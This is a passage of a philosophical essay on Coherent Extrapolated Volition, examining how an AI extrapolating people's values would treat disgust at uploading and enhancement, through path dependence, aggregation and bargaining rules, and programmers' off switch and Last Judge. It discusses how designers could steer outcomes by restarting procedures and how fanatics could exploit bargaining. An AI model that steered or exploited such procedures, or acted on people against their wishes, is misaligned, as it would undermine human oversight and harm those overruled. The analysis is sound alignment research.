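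Kanwal and Tran also describe evidence that choosing often makes people value the option they took more and the one they rejected less. Refusing to meet an upload could therefore strengthen the aversion that led to the refusal. The effect occurs mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain, so it is a greater danger for someone who is wavering than for someone as revolted as Helen. None of this research followed anyone through an idealization, so it makes path dependence plausible but doesn't show how large it would be.

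### One judge for every life

An AI might try to avoid the problem by giving a single extrapolated Helen *all* the relevant experiences and consulting her only at the end. If she has had them all, it is not obvious why their order should matter.

Sobel in 1994 and the philosopher Connie Rosati in 1995 argued that no such judge is possible. They were criticizing full-information theories of a person's good, such as Railton's. Norlin (1995) explains in a review of Rosati's paper that these theories require a person to comprehend, imaginatively as well as intellectually, the various ways her life might go. As Shemmer summarizes the objection, to compare these lives the judge would have to know each one as the person living it would experience it. The judge would then have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time, but occupying one excludes occupying the others.

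Disgust is a good example of such a conflict. One version of Helen might live happily as an upload for thirty years, while another spends those years in a village where everyone regards uploads as abominations. The village Helen's horror is partly a horror of something she has never experienced, so no judge can both feel that horror and remember enjoying life as an upload.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author, applies Sobel's argument to CEV. Sobel claimed that people can't evaluate some lives without living them, and that living one life can bias their experience of the next. He thought the most plausible remedy was to give the judge amnesia after each life and restore all her memories at the end.

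This is rather like the ice-cream test that Sobel used years later to defend idealization. That test works because the taster is much the same person after each spoonful, but she may not be after a whole life. When Helen's memories return, she must look back on all her lives from some outlook, and remembering a life from a different outlook can be very unlike living it. She might shudder at the memory of having been an upload, or she might pity the woman in the village. Amnesia removes the effect of the order, but it doesn't determine which outlook she ends with. Sobel also worried that the process would drive the judge insane.

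Shemmer thinks the argument succeeds against full-information theories as they stand. As crazy88 and their co-author point out, it is weaker against CEV, which is meant as a way to find out what is good for people with reasonable accuracy, not to define it. CEV can therefore use judges who each have only some of the relevant knowledge. They suggest a parliament of Helens, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, who vote and trade with one another and don't need amnesia.

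The parliament has its own problems, because no member can compare her life with all the others and somebody has to decide which Helens get seats. If most of the lives open to Helen would drive her mad, choosing members at random could produce what the post calls "a vote by the mad". With a parliament, the result depends less on the order of the steps but heavily on which members are chosen.

Rosati also worried that, even if the judge is possible, informing someone so thoroughly would change her personality in many ways, possibly for the worse. Helen, who distrusted her enlarged self, might likewise reply that the judge isn't really her.

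### Before and after the bite

The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a case in which a person's attitudes before and after a change are opposed. In a 2014 post on Oxford University Press's blog, she asks readers to imagine having the chance to become vampires. They would drink the blood of humanely farmed animals, avoid sunlight and sleep in a coffin. All their friends have already become vampires, love it, and would never go back. The friends can't explain why to a human, who would have to become a vampire to know what it is like. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of her book *Transformative Experience*, Paul adds that the bite is painless and that vampires look fantastic in everything they wear.

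Paul calls such experiences transformative, and Friedman (2015) quotes her two definitions in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it substantially changes her core preferences or how she experiences being herself. Uploading could easily be transformative in both ways.

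Friedman also reconstructs Paul's argument from cases like this. To choose rationally, a person needs preferences based on information about the outcomes. She normally gets this information by imagining what each outcome would be like for her, but she can't properly imagine a kind of experience she has never had. She could rely on statistics or her friends' testimony instead, but Paul thinks this would alienate her from her own choice. So she can't rationally choose to become a vampire based on what it would be like, or rationally refuse on that basis, however revolting she finds the thought of drinking blood.

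The case has the same structure as the choice between I-W-E and I-E-W. If you decide before the bite whether to keep your horror, you keep it, but after the bite it is already gone. Asking you again later doesn't help, because you will probably be glad of your choice whether you refused the bite or accepted it.

Bykvist (2015), in a review also titled *Transformative Experience*, calls Paul's conclusion surprising, because on the face of it a person can rationally choose not to become a vampire. Friedman gives a good reason to agree with Bykvist. Paul seems to allow that someone who has never been in a shark's jaws can rationally prefer to stay out of them. She might feel ecstasy while the shark mauled her, but nobody takes that possibility seriously. If incomplete information is enough for a rational choice in the shark case, it is hard to see why it should never be enough in the others.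 People also have reasons that don't concern how an experience would feel. Prospective parents, for example, consider whether they can afford a child and whether they want to give life to someone.

The dispute depends on what Helen's revulsion is about. If she wants to keep her body for its own sake, she doesn't need to know what being an upload feels like. But if she is predicting that life inside the computer would disgust her, Paul's argument has some force, because she has much less to base her prediction on than a swimmer who expects a shark bite to hurt. The swimmer knows about pain from other injuries, but Helen has no experience of being without a body.

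According to Bykvist, Paul thinks people can choose transformative experiences rationally if they value discovering what the experience is like, whether it turns out to be good or bad. This would make Helen's revulsion irrelevant, and her choice would depend only on her curiosity. But curiosity can't be the only consideration, because someone may be curious about the taste of human flesh and still have excellent reasons not to taste it.

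*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* takes a different approach to lives that change what a person wants, arguing that how good a life is for someone depends on how she feels about it while she is leading it, not on how she would have felt had she never led it. On this view, Helen's horror today does not count against an uploaded life that she would enjoy, nor does an upload's pity for people with bodies count against the life Helen has now. Since each life is judged only by the attitudes she would have while leading it, nobody has to live them all in some order.

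The AI would still have to compare the two Helens' contentment, which is hard if uploading has changed what contentment means to her. The view is also about how good a life is for the person living it, and people care about other things too. Tom could agree that he would be perfectly content without his disgust at enhancement and still want to keep that disgust.

### Hoping that the paths converge

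Carlsmith treats path dependence as a problem for anyone who thinks that a person should value whatever an idealized version of her would value. Even if the idealized person will eventually learn every fact, read every novel and have every relevant experience, she may end up with different values depending on which came first. Ordinary lives are path-dependent too. In Carlsmith's example, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency, and soon you have moved with her to Delaware, where you read Seneca and spend your time with libertarians.

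Having more information may not make different orders of steps lead to the same result. If a person can't work out from the facts she has now which of two things to want for its own sake, Carlsmith argues, having all the facts may not help her either. She can't always appeal to her own view of how to idealize herself, because she may be torn about that too, and her answer may depend on the weather or on what she had for breakfast. Asking the *idealized* person which idealization to use would be circular, like telling a group that disagrees about voting methods to settle it with a vote by the best method.

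People who avoid obvious missteps might still end up in much the same place, whatever order they take the steps in. This happens in the toy model if nothing is permanent and every offer can be repeated. Helen's aversion then falls towards 0 from any starting point, because the only steps that change it lower it. If real idealization made everyone's disgust vanish in the same way, designers would still need to tell whether that was growth or drift. Carlsmith has a related worry that some harmful idea might take over every version of a person on the way to full information, whichever route she took.

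A reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that people lose nothing by betting on convergence only if their values are still unsettled. Helen's are, since she sometimes envies her sister and sometimes doesn't. If the paths converge, she finds out what she would value, and if they don't, one result is as good as another. Someone with firm convictions could give up something she thought worth fighting for and get the arbitrary output of a procedure in return, so Tom would be taking a much bigger risk than Helen.

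Partial convergence is more likely, and it can still be useful. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could, so he can treat brick-eating as a mistake even if those selves disagree about much else. Similarly, the six Helens in the toy model disagree about uploading, but all of them would presumably object if the AI uploaded her in her sleep without asking her first.

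### What CEV does when the results differ

Yudkowsky wants the AI to work out a range of possible results rather than one answer. He calls the unpredictability of a person's volition its spread, and Helen's spread is greater if her attitude depends on the order of the steps. Where the extrapolations diverge, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If spread and self-contradiction together become too great, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer instead of guessing, or else suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way.

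But an AI can measure this kind of spread only if it compares several orders, because each order in the toy model gives one exact number. An AI that ran only I-E-W would report that Helen's revulsion dissolves, with no indication that the result might depend on the order.

Yudkowsky allows the AI to try one different order of evaluation if it extrapolates people's wishes and finds that they don't cohere. If that fails too, it should conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense. He would not let it search through all possible orders, and he insists that the procedure must not force coherence where there is none. With enough orders to choose from, one would probably produce agreement by accident.

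His rule is about finding agreement among many people, but the danger is the same for one person. A designer who could choose among the six orders could make Helen's final aversion 0, 0.6 or 0.8, and in each case truthfully say that he had applied every condition. Running all six and measuring how much the results differ avoids this danger, because nobody picks the result. That seems compatible with Yudkowsky's limit, and he says elsewhere in the essay that the AI should work things out "both ways" and compute the spread.

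CEV also seems to put a form of endorsement early, since the AI first checks which desires Fred wants it to count. In the toy model, early endorsement protects revulsion. But the comparison is only rough, because endorsement in the model is permanent, and Yudkowsky thinks an initial procedure should not begin with steps it can't reverse. He lets the order of evaluation repeat until the answer stops changing, as long as it isn't circular. To avoid circularity, a person can first ask which definition of wisdom she would choose if she knew more and thought faster, and then use that definition to ask which one she would choose if she were wiser.

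Repeating the question may still leave Helen with two possible stable answers. Suppose an informed Helen wants her revulsion to count. She avoids uploads, never gets used to them, and gives the same answer every time the AI asks. A slightly different Helen wants her revulsion discounted, makes friends with uploads, and also keeps giving the same answer each time.

Yudkowsky accepts that the whole procedure could behave similarly, with different satisfactory definitions of volition leading to different stable endpoints, each the best by its own standard. They might also all lead to the same endpoint. The AI could survey the endpoints to see whether one is obviously better. If none is, he is content with any of them ("okay. Whatever"), provided that people end up with a nice place to live. He adds that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could also have a huge effect on the future.

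This relaxed attitude is reasonable if everyone could live with any of the endpoints, but less reasonable if people at each endpoint would be horrified by the others. Contented uploads would consider their world a nice place to live, but a Helen who had kept her revulsion might consider it a catastrophe. We can't use the proviso to choose between these endpoints until somebody has said whose idea of a nice place counts.

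### Acting on an unsettled result

If the AI has run every order it considers reasonable and the results still differ, it could average them. Over the six orders in the toy model, Helen's aversion averages 0.6, so her revulsion survives in a slightly weaker form. But if the AI leaves out the three orders in which she decides before she has the facts, the average drops to 0.4, low enough that she would discard the aversion if it came up for endorsement. The result therefore depends on which orders the designer lists and how much weight each one gets. The AI also can't act on an average, since it can't partly upload Helen.

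A parliament handles this better because its members can bargain. Five of the six Helens still have an aversion at the end, so they would probably win a simple vote. But they could also agree with the sixth to leave Helen's body alone while she is healthy and have someone raise the subject again if she falls ill, so that her revulsion decides the matter only for now.

The AI could instead act only on what all the orders share, which is close to Yudkowsky's own policy. In practice this protects revulsion. Even if Helen's aversion falls to 0, she merely doesn't mind uploading, which is a poor reason for an AI to upload her. Leaving her as she is fits all six results. However, the policy would protect a silly revulsion as well as a wise one, and it is still little help to Helen if she is dying. Ruth, meanwhile, now wishes to be rid of her disgust at her enhanced colleague Anton, and most of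 the orders support that wish. If a single odd order preserved the disgust, the AI could not rely on her wish.

Letting the person choose the order respects her more than averaging does, but what she is choosing depends on what she knows. If the AI tells Helen where each order leads, she is in effect choosing the result, and she will choose it with the revulsion she has today. Tom would ask for endorsement first so that nothing could soften him. Ruth would ask for information and exposure first, hoping that little revulsion would be left to endorse. If the AI doesn't tell them where the orders lead, they can choose only on general grounds. Helen might want to learn the facts before spending time with uploads, because befriending them could make her hope that the facts were reassuring. This reason is sensible and doesn't assume uploading is good or bad, but it doesn't settle when she should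 decide whether to keep her revulsion.

The remaining possibility is to accept that there is no fact about what Helen would want in the end. Idealization then neither exposes her revulsion as a mistake nor confirms it as a value. Carlsmith is fairly comfortable with this. He suggests treating idealized selves as advisers whose authority depends on how far the person decides to trust them, and he thinks some choices about what to value create an answer instead of discovering one. He says that even if every path led to the same idealized self, a person could still reject that self.

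Accepting the indeterminacy works best if the AI also acts on what the orders share. It leaves Helen's body alone, keeps uploading available, and doesn't claim to know which Helen is the real one. Yudkowsky would also have it keep quiet, because he thinks an AI that displayed its reasoning or argued with people would discourage them from working out their own philosophies. But silence seems wrong on this point. If Helen is thinking of spending a month with her uploaded sister to find out how she feels, she should know that the month may change how she feels, as may putting it off.

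## How many people's aversions are combined

Suppose an AI reaches a settled answer for each person, but the answers differ. Tom recoils from uploading, as he does from enhancement, and his extrapolated self still recoils from it. Helen's sister wants to upload, and would want to even more if she knew more and thought longer. If Tom cared only about his own body, the AI could leave him as he is and upload her. But he doesn't want anyone to upload. An AI that acts for humanity as a whole has to decide whether to make uploading available, so it needs some way to combine their wishes.

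A population's wishes may be easier to predict than one person's. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of extrapolated people would agree with some proposition. Such an AI could predict roughly how many people would accept uploading even if Helen's answer depended on the order of the steps.

### Blocking and creating

Under CEV, the AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, which Yudkowsky stresses is not a simple majority vote. Coherence rises as more people actively agree, and when people support their wishes with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less than clear opposition.

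The rules are meant to make it easier to counter coherence than to create it, and the AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Distance, muddle and spread also weaken a "do this" faster than a "don't", as in Yudkowsky's cheesecake example.

Yudkowsky suggests that a minor, muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 percent. He gives no formula, but invented numbers can illustrate the idea. Suppose a side's weight is its share of the population multiplied by the strength and clarity of its preference. If 60 percent of people mildly favour uploading (strength 0.3) and are rather muddled about it (clarity 0.5), their weight is 0.09. If 10 percent are firmly and clearly opposed (strength 1, clarity 1) and the rest don't care, the opponents narrowly win with a weight of 0.10.

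In a second case, everyone's wishes are clear, so only share and strength matter if the AI ignores distance. Seventy percent are in favour at strength 0.8 and 30 percent are opposed at strength 1, so the supporters win easily. But these wishes may belong to selves so far from present people that distance cuts the weight of support to a quarter and the weight of opposition to a half.

| Case | In favour | Opposed |
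|---|---|---|
| Mild majority, firm minority | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.10 |
| Large majority, before distance | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |
| Large majority, after distance | 0.56 × ¼ = 0.14 | 0.30 × ½ = 0.15 |

If distance halved both sides' totals, the supporters would still win by 0.28 to 0.15. They lose because distance reduces their total by a larger fraction than it reduces their opponents'.

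Rules like these favour disgust. People usually feel it strongly, and strong emotion can take the place of a philosophy. The wish to keep something away is also very clear, and the AI can satisfy it by not acting. It is often a short-distance wish, because the person already has it, whereas a wish for uploading may appear only after decades of extrapolation. The first case may even be realistic, at least for people as they are now. The surveys of uploading found mildly favourable opinions in one sample and little disgust on average in another, so a small group could still be as revolted as Tom.

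The rules protect only revulsion that survives extrapolation, so Ruth's would add nothing to the opposing side. An objection also needs more agreement the more possible futures it rules out. Tom would need many more people on his side than Helen would, because a ban on all uploading rules out a vast range of futures, while a ban on uploading Helen against her will rules out very little.

However, it isn't always obvious which side is saying "don't". If Helen's sister is dying, the sister can say "don't let me die" as sincerely as Tom says "don't upload her". Favouring the side that says "don't" then helps only if the AI has already decided what counts as leaving things alone.

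### The demotion of the rules

Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky takes back much of this. He says he had confused the initial dynamic with a "Nice Place to Live". The initial dynamic is the first procedure for extrapolating volition, meant to find out what procedure people want. A Nice Place to Live is a good world for people to settle in. He now treats the rules about coherence and influence as optional features of such a world, which may appear in the initial dynamic only if they don't make that dynamic hard to replace.

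Yudkowsky worries that rules that make blocking easy also make the programmers' mistakes hard to fix. If people could improve the procedure only by near-unanimous agreement, they might never make a large improvement. A rule requiring compromise is especially hard to remove, because people would have to compromise on how to remove it. He therefore wants a "sufficiently strong win" to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely, though he doesn't say how strong the win must be.

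This leaves revulsion with no guaranteed protection. Suppose 80 percent of extrapolated people accept uploading and 20 percent are revolted by it. Under the original rules, the 20 percent would have a good chance of blocking it. After the demotion, the 80 percent might first adopt a procedure in which blocking is no easier than creating, and then use it to approve uploading. Yudkowsky describes a worse version, in which a selfish 80 percent vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent or to ensure that they grow up selfish too. He calls this a real possibility and declines to rule it out in advance. A majority could presumably also arrange for Tom to outgrow his disgust.

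The majority may not want to do any of this. Yudkowsky guesses that people would choose a successor with a built-in bill of rights, but he won't write one because he thinks he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. Even an enthusiast for uploading has some reason to keep a rule that protects strong aversions, since she probably has a strong aversion of her own. But Tom's protection would then depend on other people's sympathy or prudence, not just on the strength of his revulsion.

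There is still a good argument for the demotion. If white Americans in 1800 had built such an AI, and their disgust at interracial marriage had survived a poor first attempt at extrapolation, rules that favoured strong, clear aversions would have helped to entrench that disgust.

### Whether people would converge

How people's aversions are combined would matter little if their extrapolated selves all agreed. Yudkowsky thinks people would agree more than their present quarrels suggest, because many disagreements depend on factual errors, bad reasoning, or impulses that would matter less to people if they were who they wished they were. The conditions of CEV are supposed to correct all of these.

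He also argues that kind wishes combine better than cruel ones. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, so their wishes cancel out. Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone, so their wishes add up, like photons in a laser.

The argument that hatreds cancel out works best when two groups of similar size hate each other. If nine tenths of a population hate the other tenth, the small group's hatred can't cancel much. Disgust at a *practice* doesn't cancel in this way, because everyone who recoils from uploading wants it not to happen, and their wishes add up as well as Gandhi's and King's do. An equal and opposite disgust would exist only if uploads came to find bodies just as revolting.

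In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith argues that Yudkowsky's reasons for fearing AI also count against the idea that people's values would converge. Yudkowsky thinks a powerful AI with slightly wrong values would produce an almost worthless future. If its values left out boredom, for example, it might repeat a single perfect experience forever. But Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endless repetition, or with life in a machine that supplies pleasant illusions. If they still felt that way after reflection, they would be close, by Yudkowsky's standards, to a "paperclipper", the standard example of an AI with alien values, which turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

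People's aversions might converge once idealized, but Carlsmith calls robust convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Yudkowsky holds that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its goals, so an AI that reflects on its goals could end up almost anywhere. Carlsmith asks why the same isn't true of people. People start closer to each other than to AIs, but nobody has shown that they start close enough to converge. Many human values are also selfish or partial, and two egoists can agree on every fact and still each want everything for themselves.

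Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, who likens moral theories to train lines around San Francisco. Any line will take you from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but after that one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Moral views could diverge in the same way over uploading. Someone who values the continued life of the body and someone who values the continuation of the mind want much the same things from ordinary medicine. They may not notice that they disagree until a machine can preserve the mind while destroying the body.

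*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, argues that present agreement may not last. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together whatever directions they took, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. People also have reasons to conform that may not last. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

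The essay adds a dilemma about whether there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If there are, the correct view will probably strike most people as weird, and they may not want to act on it even if they learn it. If there aren't, people have to idealize their values in whatever way they prefer, and they can differ over how much weight to give their intuitions, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far to let reflection change their views. So two people who both reason impeccably about uploading could end up disagreeing more than when they started, much as Helen could reach either of two equilibria on her own.

 

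But CEV needs less agreement than these objections assume. Forethought asks whether people would converge on a nearly ideal future, which is a very demanding target. Yudkowsky's later restatement of his proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, asks the AI to act only on what people agree about. If nearly everyone wants not to be turned into paperclips but people disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent them from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with the toppings. Extrapolated people could likewise agree that nobody should upload Tom by force while still disagreeing about uploading itself. That would keep Tom in his body, but it would leave open the question he most wants answered.

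### Bargaining

One way to handle the remaining disagreement is to let extrapolated people bargain. The Arbital page suggests a parliament, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed for people unsure which moral theory is right. Each person has a delegate with limited influence, who can use most of it on whatever that person cares about most. Yudkowsky's example is animal welfare. Most people wouldn't gain much from hurting animals in a world run by a superintelligence, so a small minority who strongly object should be able to prevent it. Tom's delegate could concede almost everything else in return for limits on uploading. This would restore some of the protection that the demotion removed.

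In Bostrom's model, delegates bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, though no lottery takes place. This gives minorities something to bargain with, since otherwise 51 percent could take everything. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, by Thomas Cederborg, points out that in ordinary politics nobody can suddenly start oppressing 49 percent of the population without loss or risk, but a majority with a powerful AI could.

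But the pretend lottery also helps people who want to hurt others, as Cederborg argues in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. He imagines a few fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to punish them as severely as possible. Because every delegate must act as if the fanatics might win, the heretics' delegates will accept a lesser punishment to avoid the small chance of the worst one. The lesser punishment can still be appalling if the AI can devise something far worse.

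In Yudkowsky's example, 1 percent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as the future the other 99 percent want is good. If the good future counts as 1, an empty future as 0, and hell as −100, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to the majority. They would do slightly better to give up the entire future in exchange for not being tortured. If hell were a million times as bad as the good future is good, about one fanatic in a million would be enough to cancel out the lottery's value to the majority.

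In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the objection and agreed that bargaining shouldn't start from such a lottery. Forbidding blackmail wouldn't solve the problem, because the fanatics really want the punishment and aren't just threatening it. In any case, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* doesn't fully specify the model's ban on blackmail. Extrapolation might lead most fanatics to stop wanting the punishment, but the problem would remain unless nearly all of them did.

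This matters for disgust because disgust easily turns against people. Tom wants uploading to stop but doesn't want to hurt anyone. Someone who regards uploads as abominations might want them to suffer, and would then get more from this parliament than Tom. Helen would get the least, because she only wants the AI to leave her alone and has nothing to threaten anyone with.

To solve this, Cederborg proposes giving each person a say over which preferences about them count. The AI would ignore other people's preferences about Helen unless they express concern for her well-being or she would approve of counting them. The fanatics' wish to punish her would then not count. Neither would Tom's wish that Anton had never had his implants, if it comes only from revulsion. But if Tom sincerely believes that the implants are bad for Anton, his wish still counts. The exception for well-being could also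 work against Helen, because people who want to upload her for her own good are concerned for her well-being.

### Dividing the future

People who can't agree on one future might each get part of the universe. Forethought describes a deal in which people with fairly ordinary values get the Milky Way and utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, get every other reachable galaxy. Each group gets something close to the best future it can imagine, because people with ordinary values have little use for distant galaxies and utilitarians lose very little by giving up one galaxy.

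*Stratified Utopia* develops this idea in more detail. Earth stays recognizably human, without factory farming or extreme poverty. Farther out, people live for centuries. Beyond them, people redesign their bodies, and farther still they live in computers. The outermost regions may contain no people at all. In one calculation, two sides prefer different kinds of resources, and each values its preferred kind 100 times as much as the other. If they split both kinds equally, each side gets 50.5 points, but if each takes only the kind it prefers, each gets 100. The essay puts the chance of such a future at about 5 percent.

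Helen would probably like this arrangement, because she could keep her body and stay on Earth among other people with bodies. But her sister might have to move to another galaxy, and both of them may think the arrangement isn't worth that. In the discussion under the essay, one participant imagines everybody staying on Earth while millions of copies of them live in space, but Helen's copies would be what she refused to become.

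Yudkowsky considered giving every individual their own wish and rejected it as a starting point. He argues that a collective procedure can decide to divide the future among individuals, but individuals with separate domains can't later redesign the system that separates them. Somebody also has to decide who counts as an individual before the division begins. He leaves open the possibility that extrapolated humanity would choose such a division.

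Division is much less attractive to someone who is revolted by a practice *wherever* it happens. The economist Amartya Sen studied preferences of this kind in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). A society should presumably let you have pink walls even if most people would like them white, but leaving people to their own choices can produce a result that everyone involved likes less than another. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) gives Sen's example of two men and a pornographic book. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy it even more if Prude had to. If each man decides for himself, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, even though both would prefer that only Prude read it.

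Tom resembles Prude because what other people do in their own galaxy bothers him. There may be many people like him. In Gallup's 1978 poll, most of the people who wouldn't have used IVF themselves also opposed it for others, though some may have been worried about harm to the babies. Compromise is also harder when someone finds a little of a disgusting thing nearly as bad as a lot. If Tom feels that way about uploading, moving most of it far away won't give him most of what he wants.

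*Stratified Utopia* proposes firewalls that keep people in the inner regions from learning what happens in the outer ones. This would spare Tom the disgust but wouldn't satisfy his preference, because he wants uploading not to happen, whether or not he knows about it. The essay also proposes moving people outward when they die, sometimes by uploading them, if they would endorse this on reflection. So even on Earth, what happens to Helen when she dies would depend on what an idealized Helen wants.

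A different response is to deny that Tom's preference should count. In another essay, *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith discusses "meddling preferences", which concern what other people do in a space that is properly their own. He imagines law-abiding people who fill their garages with paperclips. A liberal society leaves such people alone, even though others may find this a waste. It doesn't let them torture anyone there, however, and Carlsmith thinks this limit will apply to digital minds too. He accepts that this kind of liberalism takes a moral stand.

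On this view, Tom's standing to object depends on his reason. He is meddling if he objects because uploading disgusts him, but if he thinks it kills people and leaves replicas behind, he is trying to prevent deaths, and uploading people far away from him doesn't address that concern. The AI therefore can't divide the future fairly between Tom and Helen's sister without a view on whether people survive uploading, and it may be that no amount of knowledge can settle that question.

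Even if the AI gives Tom no veto, he could still trade for some of what he wants. He could give up part of his share of the future in return for a promise from some enthusiasts not to upload. Forethought compares such deals to buying a caged bird to set it free. But once others know how much Tom would give up, somebody with no interest in uploading could threaten to do a lot of it unless Tom hands over part of his share. The strength of Tom's revulsion helped him block what he hated under the 2004 rules, but in a market it lets others demand more from him.

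## Who sets the procedure and who may reject its result

Before an AI consults anyone, somebody has to make at least four choices, not all of them about how to combine people's wishes. Tom, who wants nobody to upload, could lose because a majority of extrapolated people disagree with him, or because a programmer decided years earlier which people the AI would extrapolate.

- *Whose minds to include.* Yudkowsky would start with the people alive when the AI begins, and let their extrapolated selves decide whether to add others, such as chimpanzees. He also raises the awkward cases of infants and people with Alzheimer's disease.
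- *How far to extrapolate.* He mentions a year of thinking and fifty years of growing up as illustrations, but doesn't fix a figure.
- *In what order to take the steps.* The order alone can preserve Helen's revulsion or remove it.
- *Which influences count.* A friendship may count and an advertising campaign may not, though either could wear a revulsion down.

The choice of which minds to count can determine the result by itself. Suppose ten thousand enthusiasts have already uploaded their minds, and each has made a million copies. If the AI counts every copy as a person, the ten billion copies outnumber everyone with a body, and revulsion at uploading becomes a minority view. If it counts each enthusiast once, they hardly affect the result. If it counts only people with bodies, the enthusiasts have no say. The AI can't settle this by asking people which rule they prefer, because somebody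 must first decide which people to ask.

Real populations differ enough for this to matter even without copies. Kazeev and Phan (2026) point out in *Position* that the countries where surveys find majorities rejecting homosexuality have well over two billion adults. A company that extrapolated only its own customers' preferences might leave out most of these people. If better conditions would remove their disapproval, leaving them out would change little, but the company would have to decide whom to include before knowing whether that was true.

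A designer might prefer to give more weight to wise and kind people. Yudkowsky strongly dislikes this idea, and says that programmers who wrote their own criteria of wisdom into the search would be "taking over the world by proxy". His worry is justified in the case of disgust, because Kass thinks that people who can't feel repugnance lack a form of wisdom, while Nussbaum thinks that people who rely on it are making a mistake. If either of them defined "wise", that definition alone could determine whether disgust survives idealization.

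How far ahead the AI extrapolates matters in a similar way. Suppose Helen would stay revolted by uploading for five years, be at ease with it for the next thirty, and then turn against it again after seeing what uploaded societies had become. An AI that extrapolated three years ahead would report that her revulsion survives, one that extrapolated twenty years would report that it dissolves, and one that extrapolated fifty would again report that it survives.

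Yudkowsky would let the AI vary the extrapolation distance until people's medium-distance wishes cohere, provided these don't conflict with vetoes from more distant selves. Helen's later revulsion could therefore still block uploading. But an AI that looks for agreement may stop when people agree only because a fashion is at its peak.

Uploading poses a further problem of its own, because to predict Helen in enough detail, the AI might have to run a simulation so detailed that it is itself a person. The AI would then have uploaded Helen, or someone very like her, to find out whether she would mind being uploaded. Yudkowsky wants the AI to predict people without creating them, but he worries that this restriction could bias the extrapolation or block it on questions such as what counts as a sentient simulation. That question is very close to what Helen wants to know about her copy. An AI that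 is not allowed to run a conscious upload has only indirect evidence of how she would feel as one.

### Three tries and an off switch

Yudkowsky writes that programmers' choices "will make huge differences" to the result whether they like it or not. He argues that they don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else, so they should write rules for how to extrapolate and not choose the outcome. Once a CEV is running, they must not adjust it to get a result they prefer, which he counts as taking over the world. But they may refuse to continue at any point until the AI is irrevocably in motion.

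After switching the AI off, they could try a different procedure. Yudkowsky suggests extrapolating an idealized generic human, or an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. He would call it gerrymandering if they went through many procedures looking for one that suited them, so he allows about three tries. He works out that this gives them 1.6 bits of influence over the future. (Choosing among *n* options takes log₂ *n* bits, so three tries give about 1.6 bits and sixteen, which he thinks far too many, give 4.)

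One bit of influence is enough to decide whether people may upload, because that is a yes-or-no question. Suppose each procedure has an independent 50 percent chance of dissolving most people's revulsion. A team that stops and tries another procedure whenever it dislikes the answer will get the one it wants within three tries with probability 1 − (½)³, or 87.5 percent, and within sixteen tries with probability above 99.99 percent. A team that can use the off switch more than once can therefore crudely steer the result. Yudkowsky's limit on the programmers' influence works only if they stop for reasons unrelated to the answer they were hoping for, such as evidence that the extrapolation has broken down.

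The economist Robin Hanson doubted that such restraint makes the project neutral. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky insisted that good programmers never write their personal values into an AI, and that setting up its values is a much more abstract operation. Hanson replied that wanting the AI to follow an abstract procedure is still the designer's own wish. He added that many people would see an attempt to put such an AI in charge of the world as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky answered that someone who volunteers to split a pie into equal shares also acts on his own values, but is not on the same moral level as someone who takes the whole pie.

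Yudkowsky is right about the motive, but his comparison to sharing a pie assumes that everyone wants a share. Someone revolted by the thought of a machine modelling her inner life will not feel that she has received her fair share when it models her as carefully as everyone else. CEV partly allows for her objection, since the AI is supposed to fail early and harmlessly if it predicts that people wouldn't want a machine without a soul to predict them. But it would have to predict them to find this out, and it would act on the revulsion of their extrapolated selves, which may be weaker than what she feels now.

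### The Last Judge

Programmers with an off switch need a way to know when to use it, and the obvious one is to look at the predicted outcome before the AI acts on it. Yudkowsky considers giving this job to a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the outcome once and answers only yes or no. He leaves open whether a finished theory would call for such a judge, and thinks one would be hard to set up safely.

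Yudkowsky worries that the judge would give the past a veto over the future. He compares 1800 with 2000 and notes that some Americans of 1800 would be horrified that federal law had made every state accept that black people are people, which they saw as the personal opinion of a few white people. Abolitionists who recoiled from interracial marriage might have doubted abolition if they had known it would lead there, so disgust at a distant consequence could have turned them against a reform they supported. He thinks something in our own future is guaranteed to horrify us in the same way, because things will get better.

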